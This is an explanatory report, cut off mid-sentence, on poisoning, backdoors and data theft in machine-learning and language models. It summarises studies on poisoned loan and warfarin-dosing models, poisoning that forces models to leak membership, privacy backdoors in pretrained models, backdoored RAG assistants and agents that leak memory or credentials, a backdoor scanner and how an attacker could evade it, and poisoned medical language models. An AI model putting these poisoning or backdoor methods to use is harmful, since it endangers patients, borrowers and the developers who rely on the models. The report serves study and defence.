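An attacker who has copied a dataset or added false records to one is often better placed to do the other, although copying a dataset does not change the model and adding false records does not in itself reveal the real ones. Mercor, for example, lost personal data because criminals had first altered a software library, which was a loss of integrity. Similar links run in both directions between training data and models.

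### Stolen credentials that allow changes

A credential that only lets its holder read a dataset mainly endangers the people in the data. If the holder can also change the dataset, the people on whom a model trained on it is used are at risk too. In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports 1,681 working tokens, which opened the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 gave write access as well as read access, 77 of them to an organisation's account.

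The tokens gave access to more than ten thousand private models and allowed changes to 14 datasets that each had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. The researchers showed that the write access was real by creating a model page called "test" under Meta's name. Lanyado does not report that anyone tampered with the datasets.

Someone with write access to a dataset can poison it far more easily than an outsider can. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments on websites would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into a finished dataset. Someone with a token that grants write access could add 250 documents directly, although a developer's filters might later remove some of them.

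Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face tightened its rules after May 2024, when it detected unauthorised access to its app-hosting service and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the credentials stored there. *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) says the company had removed organisation-wide tokens and made "fine-grained" tokens, which the owner can restrict to a particular model or dataset, the default. Hugging Face also planned to retire the older, broader tokens "in the near future", but they are still available, according to its current guide, *User access tokens*. Organisations on paid plans can refuse them and require an administrator to approve each new token. Anyone who finds a leaked token can now cancel it, even without rights over the account.

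According to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, Hugging Face also scans every repository for passwords and keys, using a tool made by Truffle Security. Yet in 2026, Truffle Security scanned the site's public datasets and found many working credentials. Part of the problem is that Hugging Face can cancel its own tokens but not a database password or another company's key.

Read-only access limits the damage, but the copied data may include credentials that allow changes elsewhere, as Cursor's traces did.

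### Poisoning data the attacker cannot see

A thief can also use a stolen dataset to design poison, by testing false records on a surrogate model before submitting them to the real developer. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing poison designed on the real training data with poison designed on a substitute dataset. The attacker in the second case knew the learning algorithm and what kinds of facts each record contained, but not the records themselves or the model's parameters. The team added this attacker's poison to the real training data, then divided the resulting model's average squared error by the error from poison designed on the real data. A ratio of 1 means that seeing the real data gave no advantage.

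The team calculated 12 ratios, covering two attack methods, two types of linear regression and three datasets (patients, loans and house prices). Nine were between 0.89 and 1.11. The other three were 0.479, 1.301 and 1.779. In the last two cases, the poison designed on substitute data did more damage than poison designed on the real data. This can happen because the attack improves its false records step by step and may not find the most harmful ones, even with the real data. The highest and lowest ratios both came from the house-price data, which had 275 features for only 1,400 records, so one sample may differ a good deal from another.

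Keeping training data secret therefore looks like a weak defence against poisoning, at least for simple models. But the substitute records presumably came from the same public collections as the real ones, and an outsider might have only less similar data. Stolen data gave a clearer advantage in the evasion experiments on eye images, where attacks developed on surrogates misled the target more often if the surrogates had been trained on the target's own images.

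Attackers who plant a backdoor in a language model may need even less knowledge, because they can teach the model a new response to a trigger without tailoring their examples to the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, however, appeared only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, so an attacker relying on that effect would have to know or guess what other data the developer would use.

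### Poison that makes a model leak

In some encryption systems, a person who can alter a coded message can use that ability to read it. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that training data has a similar weakness. The attacker, who wants to learn something about another person's record, adds false records once, before training, and afterwards can only query the finished model.

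The attacker needs a model whose answers depend on whether the developer's data already contained that record. Adding copies of the record would not achieve this, because the model would memorise it either way.

A model might classify a patient by a majority vote of the three most similar records. The attacker plants three records close to the target patient, one with the correct diagnosis and two with a wrong one. If the patient's own record is not in the data, the wrong diagnosis wins by two votes to one. If the patient's record is in the data, it displaces one of the two with the wrong diagnosis, and the correct diagnosis wins by two to one. The attacker can then learn from a single query whether the patient was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this kind of attack always succeeds against models that use such votes.

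Neural networks do not count votes, so poisoning makes their leaks more likely without making them certain. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate of membership inference, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 7% | 59% |
| False-positive rate, at a true-positive rate of 50% | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number | 9,018 | 230 |

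The membership results come from an image classifier and required only eight poisoned images per target, or 0.02 percent of the training data. The secret number was in a language model's training text, to which the team added 64 poisoned sentences. Guessing the number at random would have taken a median of about 500,000 attempts.

Suppose the rates in the first row also applied to medical records, and an attacker thought there was a 1 percent chance that a particular person's record was in the data. A positive test result could raise that estimate to about 41 percent without poisoning and 86 percent with it.

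Poisoning most affected the records that had been safest. A typical record is normally hard to detect because the model would behave much the same without it, but poisoning made typical records about as exposed as the most unusual ones.

To use this attack, the attacker must already have a candidate record to test or know what form the secret takes, and needs separate poisoned examples for each target. The team did not require the poisoned examples to look normal, so a developer who inspected the data might notice them.

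In another version of the attack, the attacker supplies up to half of the training data without choosing a target. This cut the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records by a factor of eight. Two hospitals might create these conditions if they trained a shared model using cryptography to hide their records from each other. One hospital could follow the protocol exactly but contribute false records, then learn more about the other's patients from the finished model.

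Differential privacy still protects people here because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one.

### Tampered models that expose later data

Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own records. If an attacker has tampered with the model, it can expose those records even though the attacker never had access to them. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of pretrained models so that an attacker could reconstruct individual examples from the data later used to fine-tune them. The method worked on several types of model, including transformers, the design used for most language models.

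Tampering also undermines weak differential privacy. Some developers accept a large ε because they expect real attacks to reveal much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr found that an attacker who had tampered with the pretrained model could come close to that limit, which leaves little protection when ε is large.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that needs only query access to the finished product. A malicious supplier trains a model to repeat questions from its training data when it receives a secret instruction. Another developer then fine-tunes the model on private questions, and the same instruction makes it repeat those. The supplier can often find targets because developers commonly say which model they started from.

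A separate paper with a similar title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference more precise. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, which are short codes that are calculated from a file and change if anyone alters it. A checksum would expose a doctored copy of a well-known model, but would not help if the original publisher was the attacker.

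Backdoored assistants can also reveal information that was never training data. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that look up private documents to answer questions. An attacker who had controlled the model's training could later extract those documents through queries alone in 58 to 100 percent of attempts. The test counted an answer as a leak if it overlapped enough with the documents. Untampered models met that standard in 40 to 44 percent of tests on computer code, so the code results overstate the backdoor's effect. On medical conversations and company emails, the rate for untampered models was 1 percent or less.

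*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack that works against an assistant that remembers details about its user. The victim has to install the tampered model, and the assistant must be able to read its stored memory and send requests to outside servers. Hosted services that strictly limit which servers an assistant can contact are less exposed. Pallakonda and colleagues built an agent that steals credentials. If a stolen credential had write access, the attacker could use it to poison more data.

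### Using memorisation to find a backdoor

Memorisation endangers the people in the data, but it can also help a defender, because a poisoned model may memorise the poisoned data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, presents a scanner based on this idea. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

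The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often respond with the poisoned examples they were trained on, including the trigger. The scanner then finds strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

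Next, it puts each candidate string x in front of ordinary questions p and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signs that x is a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious.

- L_attn is low when the model largely ignores the candidate string while processing the question, because models tend to process a trigger separately from the text around it.
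- L_ent is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, as it does when a trigger forces one fixed reply.
- L_div is low when the answer that the model would normally give has become unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them sharply changes its output. A candidate often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

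Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (87.8 percent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or it was not in the final ten.

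Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower rate could produce many false alarms on a large model-sharing site. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors and the false-positive rate was 1 percent, the scanner would find about 88 of the backdoored models and wrongly flag about 999 clean ones.

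The tests also mostly used fixed triggers, and the team planted all but two of the backdoors itself. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and can't check commercial models that outsiders can only query. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model as safe.

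Backdoors that respond to a subject or tone may be harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The experiment used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it tests the idea that models leak poisoned training data unprompted, not the whole scanner.

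Protecting privacy could also make the scanner less effective. Training a model to memorise less better protects the people in its training data, but the model may also leak less of any poisoned data for the scanner to find.

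## Financial harm to individuals

Theft of training data can lead to fraud against the people it describes, while poisoning can distort the prices that lenders, insurers and banks set and the decisions they make. There are good statistics on fraud because governments have surveyed identity-theft victims for years, but the evidence on poisoned financial models comes from experiments.

### How criminals turn stolen records into money

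The simplest fraud uses an account the victim already has. A thief with a card number can buy goods until the bank notices. To open a new account, the thief usually needs more information, such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, which US lenders and tax officials use to identify people. The thief then borrows in the victim's name and never repays, so the lender pursues the victim. Pictures of a driving licence, like those stolen from Uber's drivers, help if the lender asks for proof of identity.

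One fraud often leads to another. For example, a thief who gets into someone's email can ask other companies to send password-reset links there. Help Net Security's *Identity theft is turning into a chain reaction for victims* describes this pattern among 6,188 people who sought help from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit organisation, in the year to March 2026. Among those with several problems, account takeover and new-account fraud often occurred together.

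In tax fraud, the thief files a false return under the victim's number and collects a refund. When the victim files the real return, the tax agency already has the false one and must work out which is genuine.

Stolen details also make scams more convincing. Someone with Mercor's records could pose as the company's payroll department and mention a project that a worker had done. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received over 1 million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of more than $3.5 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). These figures include scams in which the scammer had no stolen data and called or texted people at random.

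### How many people lose money

The most detailed official figures come from a national survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimates that 23.9 million people, or 9 percent of US residents aged 16 or over, were victims of identity theft within a year. About 59 percent of them had financial losses, which totalled $16.4 billion.

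Banks and other companies repaid most of this money. Only 12 percent of victims had unreimbursed losses from their most recent incident when surveyed. Half of those had lost $100 or less, but a few large losses raised the average to $790. Based on the averages, victims bore about $2.4 billion, or a fifth, of the roughly $12 billion lost in these most recent incidents.

| Most recent incident | Victims | Share out of pocket | Average out-of-pocket loss among them |
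|---|---|---|---|
| Existing credit card | 7.3 million | 9.4% | $460 |
| Existing bank account | 5.7 million | 18.5% | $760 |
| Existing email or social media account | 3.9 million | 4.9% | $1,340 |
| New account in the victim's name | 0.8 million | 9.2% | $1,900 |
| Other misuse, such as tax or benefit fraud | 1.6 million | 8.6% | $1,540 |

Types of fraud that need an identity number or documents are rarer than card fraud, but they cost more for the victims who bear a loss.

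More recent figures count reports instead of victims. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* states that the FTC received 1,358,253 identity-theft reports in 2025, up 19.6 percent from 2024. Of these, 597,770 involved credit cards and 210,030 involved loans or leases. The rise may partly reflect a greater willingness to report, since only about 1 percent of the victims in the 2021 survey had contacted the FTC. The $15.8 billion in the title covers all kinds of fraud, and about half of it came from investment scams, so it does not measure the cost of data breaches.

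### How long repair takes

By the time of the 2021 survey, 86 percent of victims had resolved any financial or credit problems, more than half of them within a day. But in a later survey that Experian summarises, 48 percent of victims who had gone to the Identity Theft Resource Center for specialist help were still dealing with the fraud, compared with 6 percent of those who had not.

Tax fraud takes especially long to resolve. Identity-theft victims' cases take about 611 days on average, against an expected 120, according to an August 2026 update to *Reduce Average Time to Resolve Identity Theft Victim Assistance Cases* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). During the 2026 filing season, the specialist staff spent about 16 percent of their hours on these cases and 82 percent answering telephones. ABC News' *IRS did better than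 expected in tax season after slashing staff* reports that callers to the line for identity-theft victims still got through only 19 percent of the time, and that more than 500,000 people were waiting.

A delayed refund costs the victim money even if the IRS eventually pays it in full. A victim who borrows $3,000 to replace a refund of that size for 611 days, at a simple annual rate of 20 percent, would pay about $1,000 in interest. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) expressed particular concern for victims who depend on their refunds.

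### Why victims can rarely trace a fraud to one breach

Only 21 percent of the victims in the 2021 survey knew how the thief got their information. Many companies hold the same name, address and Social Security number, and a copy looks the same whichever company it came from. Thieves also get these details from stolen post, fake websites and card readers.

People who have been in a breach are more likely to suffer identity theft, but that does not show whether a breach caused any particular theft. In *Data Breach Notifications and Identity Theft, 2021*, Harrell (2024) found that 24 percent of identity theft victims had learned of a breach involving their information in the past year, compared with 11 percent of other people. Since 9 percent of all people were victims, about 18 of every 100 people who had learned of a breach suffered identity theft, compared with 8 of every 100 who had not.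 Even if breaches caused the whole difference, 8 of those 18 would have become victims anyway, and nobody could tell which 8. The difference may also have other causes. For example, people with many accounts give thieves more to steal and deal with more companies that might notify them of a breach. The survey also did not record whether the notice or the theft came first.

Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, looked for an effect on the whole population instead. They identified 19 occasions between 2008 and 2021 when breaches exposed at least 10 million records. For each, they compared the monthly number of identity-theft victims in the six months before the breach with the number in a later six-month period. When the later period began one or two months after the breach, it had about 175,000 to 190,000 more victims a month. They found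 no significant rise after months without such a breach.

This is good reason to think that very large breaches cause some identity theft, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The survey ran in only six of the years studied, so the team had to estimate the figures for the years in between. They also tested nine delays, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

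If the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, caused the whole rise in victims that followed, it produced about 1.08 million victims in six months. That is 0.7 percent of the roughly 147 million people whose records leaked. The estimated average cost per victim was $244, including lost time and healthcare. The long-run projections are less believable. The projection for the 2009 breach at Heartland, a payment company, is 171.8 million victims, which is more than the roughly 130 million records exposed.

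### Stolen faces and voices

A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue another, but nobody can issue a new face or voice. A company that checks faces usually stores a template, a set of measurements calculated from a picture, and can replace a stolen template with one calculated differently. But if the thief has a video of the person, a fake that fooled the old check may also fool the new one, because both templates describe the same face.

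A stolen recording is more dangerous when it comes with identity documents. Hackers say they took files from Mercor that included interviews and identity papers. A criminal could turn an interview into a deepfake of the worker and show it to a lender alongside the worker's real licence, or clone the worker's voice and ring a relative to ask for money. Mercor did not mention any fraud committed with the stolen files in its letter to its workers.

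The credit monitoring that Mercor offered covers only part of this risk. It alerts workers to changes in their file at one credit bureau, TransUnion. An alert could reveal a loan taken out with a deepfake, but only after the lender reported it to TransUnion. It would not reveal a phone call made in a cloned voice. The alerts stop after 24 months, while the recordings may remain useful to fraudsters for much longer. Banks and lenders can do more than victims can, by refusing to accept a face or voice alone as proof of identity.

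### How a poisoned model could misprice loans

Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning on loan records from Lending Club, a US platform where people lent money to one another. Their model predicted a loan's interest rate from details such as the loan amount and the borrower's state of residence and number of existing credit lines. They scaled the rates to between 0 and 1 and sampled 1,400 of the 887,383 available loans.

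The table gives results for LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. It compares an older attack with the strongest of four variants the team developed. The last column is the square root of the stronger attack's error, or the typical size of a mistake.

| Poisoned share of training data | Average squared error, older attack | Average squared error, strongest variant | Typical mistake, as a share of the range of rates |
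|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.026 | 0.030 | 17% |
| 16% | 0.027 | 0.0338 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.027 | 0.0376 | 19% |

If the rates had ranged from 5 to 25 percent, a typical mistake in the bottom row would have been nearly four percentage points. The attack caused only part of that error, because the model was already inaccurate without poison. Jagielski and colleagues estimated the effects on patients in their medical experiment, but they did not calculate what the loan errors would cost borrowers. Squared error also doesn't show whether a predicted rate was too high or too low, so some borrowers might have got a cheaper loan.

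The loan model was harder to damage than the house-price model, whose data fit a straight line more closely. At a 20 percent poisoning rate, the strongest attack on the house-price model produced an error of 0.369, nearly ten times as large. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that when genuine records lie close to a line, an attacker can place false ones far from it and pull the line towards them. The loan records were widely scattered, so false ones had less effect.

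An attacker would have to add about 222,000 false loans to the full dataset of 887,383 for a fifth of the total to be false. An outsider could hardly take out that many loans, so the attacker would probably need write access to the database. Not knowing the training process was less of an obstacle, because a simpler attack that needed little such knowledge did 11 percent more damage to this loan model than the best optimised attack.

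The experiment also differs from real lending. One of the model's inputs was the amount of principal the borrower had paid off, which a lender cannot know when it sets the rate. Many lenders use more flexible models than linear regression, and poisoning may affect these models differently.

The team also did not attack a working lender. The earlier poisoning attacks they cite targeted systems such as spam filters and malware detectors, not lending or insurance models. Published accounts of the Poison Fountain and Reddit campaigns do not identify anyone who lost money through a poisoned model. Known cases would be a poor guide to the true number anyway, because a borrower who gets a high quote has no quote from a clean model to compare it with.

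### What a wrong decision costs

A small error in a loan's interest rate can cost a borrower more than a typical identity theft. On a three-year loan of $10,000, raising the rate from 10 to 12 percent adds about $340 to total repayments. Similarly, if someone added false accident claims from one district to an insurer's training data, every driver there might pay a higher premium.

The harm is less evenly spread when a model decides whether to accept someone. A lender might refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 percent. If poisoned training data raises every prediction by one percentage point, the lender also refuses applicants whose predicted risk would have been between 9 and 10 percent, while those below 9 percent still qualify.

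A poisoned fraud detector could block honest people's money. Even without poisoning, the IRS's identity-theft filters flag some legitimate tax returns. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that the filters selected about 7.5 million returns over two years, and that changes meant to catch new kinds of fraud also caught more legitimate returns. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026) found that the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average once people had proved their identity.

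The losses are worse for people who miss the letter asking for proof. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* describes an IRS study of tax year 2020 that found almost 50,000 legitimate claims the agency had frozen because nobody replied. An attacker who poisoned a similar detector to flag more honest people would add to this group. Poisoning it to miss thefts would instead hurt the account owners, as evasion does.

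### Comparing the two kinds of loss

| | Stolen records | Poisoned financial model |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Usually a small share of the people in the data | Possibly every applicant, including people outside the data |
| Delay | Often a month or two, but a thief can wait for years | No effect until the company uses the model, then a risk with every decision until repair |
| What the victim sees | A strange charge, a warning from the bank or an unknown debt | An ordinary refusal or a high price |
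| Who gains | The thief, or a buyer of the data | The attacker, a competitor, the lender or nobody |

Most people whose data is stolen in a breach lose no money, while a few may lose thousands of dollars. A poisoned loan-pricing model can overcharge every borrower by a moderate amount. If it overcharged 100,000 borrowers by $340 each, they would lose $34 million in total, and perhaps none of them would complain.

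The lender would collect that $34 million even if it knew nothing of the attack. A saboteur would get no money from it, though a competitor might win customers who left the lender. An attacker who wanted to profit directly would more likely use targeted poisoning or a backdoor to get cheap loans. If those loans went unpaid, the lender would lose money first and might later raise its rates for other borrowers.

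### False debts in credit files

Identity theft can also corrupt the data that lenders rely on. When a thief borrows in someone's name and does not repay, the lender may report the missed payments to a credit bureau as the victim's. Other lenders' models, though working as designed, then use this false record and recommend a higher rate or a refusal.

The same debt can enter the training data for a later model. A lender might have 1,000 past borrowers with excellent credit histories, 20 of whom defaulted, and so estimate the risk for such people at 2 percent. Identity thieves do best by impersonating people whom lenders trust, so they take out ten loans in the names of people with similar histories and repay none. The lender now has 30 defaults among 1,010 loans, and its estimate rises to about 3 percent. Other applicants with excellent histories then pay more, although nobody has stolen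 their identities. The thieves only wanted the money, but they have changed the training data much as a deliberate poisoner would. The lender can prevent this by removing the ten loans if it discovers the fraud before training.

Some victims find out only when the false debt causes trouble. Harrell and Thompson report separate figures from the 2021 survey for people whose information thieves had used for new accounts or other fraud, not for existing accounts. About 5 percent of them discovered it through a credit report or monitoring service, and another 6 percent through problems with a loan, benefits or taxes. Among all identity-theft victims, only 7 percent contacted a credit bureau, and 39 percent of those, or about 3 percent of all victims, asked for corrections. Most of the others probably had nothing to correct because the thief had used an existing account.

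Complaints about credit bureaus and the companies that supply them with information made up 21 percent of the nearly 6.5 million reports that the FTC received in 2024, according to a summary by KPMG. This was the largest category, but it includes complaints unrelated to identity theft, so it does not show how many credit files contain a thief's debts. Correcting a file helps the victim with the next application but does not correct any model that a lender has already trained on the false default.

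## Health harm to individuals

Experiments on models that predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, allow a direct comparison of confidentiality and integrity harms. One team used such a model to uncover private facts about patients, and two others poisoned models of this kind. All three used data from the same collection of patient records. The right dose of warfarin varies about tenfold between people. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding.

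The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected the records of about 5,700 patients from 21 sites in nine countries. Each record includes the patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines, variants of two genes, and stable dose (the dose that eventually kept the patient's clotting at a safe level). *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) used this data to study confidentiality. Jagielski and colleagues used it for the medical part of their poisoning experiments, as did *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020).

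### Inferring a patient's genes from a dosing model

Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 2,644 patients. Their attacker has the model, knows a patient's stable dose and some background facts, and wants to learn which variant of a gene the patient carries. The attacker also has published figures on how common each characteristic is, but not the training records.

The attacker lists every possible record that fits the known facts, runs the model on each, and compares the predicted dose with the real one. The best guess is the gene variant t with the largest value of

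Σ π(y, f(x)) · ∏ pᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum covers all possible records x that contain t. Here f(x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the patient's real dose, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability that a patient needs y when the model predicts f(x). Each pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of one characteristic in the population.

For example, three variants of a gene might occur in 36, 34 and 30 percent of people, and the model might predict weekly doses of 38, 29 and 20 mg for a patient, depending on the variant. The patient takes 21 mg. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mg, the probability that the patient has the third variant rises from 30 to 47 percent.

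In the experiment, the attack identified the right variant of the VKORC1 gene for up to 58 percent of patients. Always guessing the most common variant would have been right for 36 percent. A model trained specifically to predict the variant did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75 percent of patients.

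The attack inferred VKORC1 variants only three percentage points more accurately for patients in the training data than for others. Most of its success therefore came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose. Learning someone's VKORC1 variant is unlikely to do them much harm, since it mainly shows how sensitive they are to warfarin. The same method could do more harm with a model whose output depends strongly on a stigmatised diagnosis.

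### When privacy protection makes treatment riskier

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained dosing models with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one patient's influence. With a privacy budget of ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 did only about five points better than guessing, and it had no advantage on patients in the training data.

The team simulated a 90-day clinical trial to find out how the noise would affect patients. They simulated each patient with three different starting doses: the standard 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary model, and a dose from a private model. A separate model of the body's response predicted how the patient's blood would clot. Simulated clinics then measured the clotting and adjusted the dose, as real clinics do. The team used the clotting levels to estimate each patient's risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

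With ε at 5 or below, the private models made these outcomes up to 1.26 times as likely as under the standard starting dose. With ε at 20 or above, they generally reduced the risks, but the attack worked almost as well as on an unprotected model. None of the five values tested, from 0.25 to 100, gave both good privacy and safer treatment. A hospital that cared about both would have done better to give everyone the standard dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes.

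The training set was small, so hiding one patient's data took a lot of noise. Better methods may also reduce the loss of accuracy. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) uses the same warfarin data to present a method that it describes as more effective than the one Fredrikson and colleagues used for linear regression.

### Poisoning a dosing model

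Jagielski and colleagues measured how far poisoning moved each patient's predicted dose from the clean model's prediction. The table gives their results for LASSO regression when a fifth of the training records were false.

| Share of patients | Minimum change in predicted dose |
|---|---|
| 75% | 93% |
| 50% | 139% |
| 25% | 224% |
| 10% | 359% |

When false records made up only 8 percent of the data, the predicted dose changed by about 75 percent or more for half the patients. Any change of more than 100 percent must be an increase, unless the model predicts a negative dose.

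An attacker would need about 1,425 invented patients to make up a fifth of the full dataset, but only about 116 to make up 2 percent. Müller and colleagues tested the smaller share because it is close to what one participant could supply. The dataset had 59 contributors, who each provided 1.7 percent of it on average. They suggest that the attacker might be a malicious doctor or someone who had bet on a fall in a company's share price.

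The attack needs no knowledge of the model. The attacker starts with similar patient records, picks those with the most extreme doses, and replaces each high dose with the lowest allowed and each low dose with the highest. The patients' other details stay the same.

Müller and colleagues call a predicted dose acceptable if it is within 20 percent of the patient's real stable dose. Poisoning 2 percent of the data reduced the number of acceptable predictions by 21 to 22 percent for most of the linear models and by 11 percent for a small neural network. If 45 of every 100 patients had received an acceptable prediction before the poisoning, a 22 percent fall would leave about 35. Huber regression, which limits the influence of extreme errors, was hardly affected.

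The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Jagielski and colleagues measured the distance from the clean model's prediction, which might have been wrong, whereas Müller and colleagues measured it from the dose that had actually suited the patient.

### From a wrong prediction to an injury

Neither poisoning team estimated how many patients would bleed or have a stroke. A model suggests a dose, but a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. Clinics also normally adjust the dose after repeated blood tests, according to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of warfarin models.

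If the clean model predicts a dose of 30 mg a week, the median in Jagielski and colleagues' data, a 139 percent increase would raise it to about 72 mg a week, or roughly 10 mg a day. Standard care in the simulated trial gave every patient this much for the first two days, so a brief period on the poisoned dose would not necessarily cause harm. The danger would grow if the patient kept taking it without a blood test. It would also be greater if the clinic followed the trial's rule for model-based treatment, which doubled the predicted dose for the first two days, although the trial capped doses at 15 mg a day.

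A doctor might question 72 mg, because about 90 percent of the clean model's predictions were 52.5 mg or less. The errors in Müller and colleagues' experiment would be harder to notice. Poisoning raised the typical model's average error from about 8.5 to 11.1 mg a week, which is still within the range reported for warfarin models. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* cites a review in which published errors ranged from 0.77 to 12.6 mg. A hospital that looked only at the average error could mistake the poisoned model for an unpoisoned but mediocre one.

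Blood tests reduce the danger from a bad starting dose but do not remove it. In Fredrikson and colleagues' simulated trial, clinics tested patients and adjusted their doses, but bad starting doses still raised the risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Those dosing errors came from noise added to protect privacy, but a poisoned model that made similar errors would probably do similar harm.

### False medical facts in language models

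Unlike a dosing model, which answers one question, a language model can give advice on any disease or drug. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether false articles could make that advice more harmful.

The team had GPT-3.5 write articles that looked like medical research but contained dangerous advice, for example that an operation worked for a condition it does not treat. Generating 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens cost less than $100. The researchers mixed such articles into The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, and trained language models from scratch. False text made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training data for six models with 1.3 billion parameters. It made up a much smaller share for larger models, which had 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens.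 Human reviewers then judged whether the models' answers to short medical prompts were harmful.

The smallest share of poisoned training data that significantly increased the rate of harmful answers was 0.001 percent. For the larger models, this is about 1.05 million tokens, or 1,750 articles, which would cost less than $4 to generate. That is about 2.5 times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject.

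A significant increase does not mean that most answers became harmful. The models were much smaller than leading commercial ones and had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions as chatbots are. The researchers put the false articles directly into the training data, so the experiment does not show how many would get past a developer's filters.

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing exams. NYU Langone, where the research leader Eric Oermann works, reports that even the most popular open benchmarks could not detect them.

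Three simple remedies also failed to reduce harmful answers significantly. Alber and colleagues told a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research summaries, and fine-tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Instructions and research summaries might work better on a model trained to use them.

### Checking medical answers against known facts

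Alber and colleagues had more success with a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. Their graph contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which an earlier project had extracted from medical literature.

The program first uses GPT-4 to break an answer into short statements, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". It then looks for the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph. If the graph does not contain the relationship, the program treats the statement as potentially harmful. Negative statements need special handling, because "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" is correct exactly when the graph has no such treatment link.

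The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3 percent were harmful, and its overall accuracy was 78.1 percent. These figures imply that about 71 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56 percent of the harmless ones. If only one passage in 100 were harmful, fewer than 2 percent of its warnings would be correct. The check can also flag a true statement because the graph is incomplete, which is likely to be a particular problem for new treatments.

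### Fine-tuning a model to give dangerous advice

An attacker who controls fine-tuning can change medical advice much more. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on 1,000 summaries of hospital notes and tested them on another 200. The harmful training answers discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, recommended unnecessary scans, and prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that increases the risk of bleeding. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave each recommendation.

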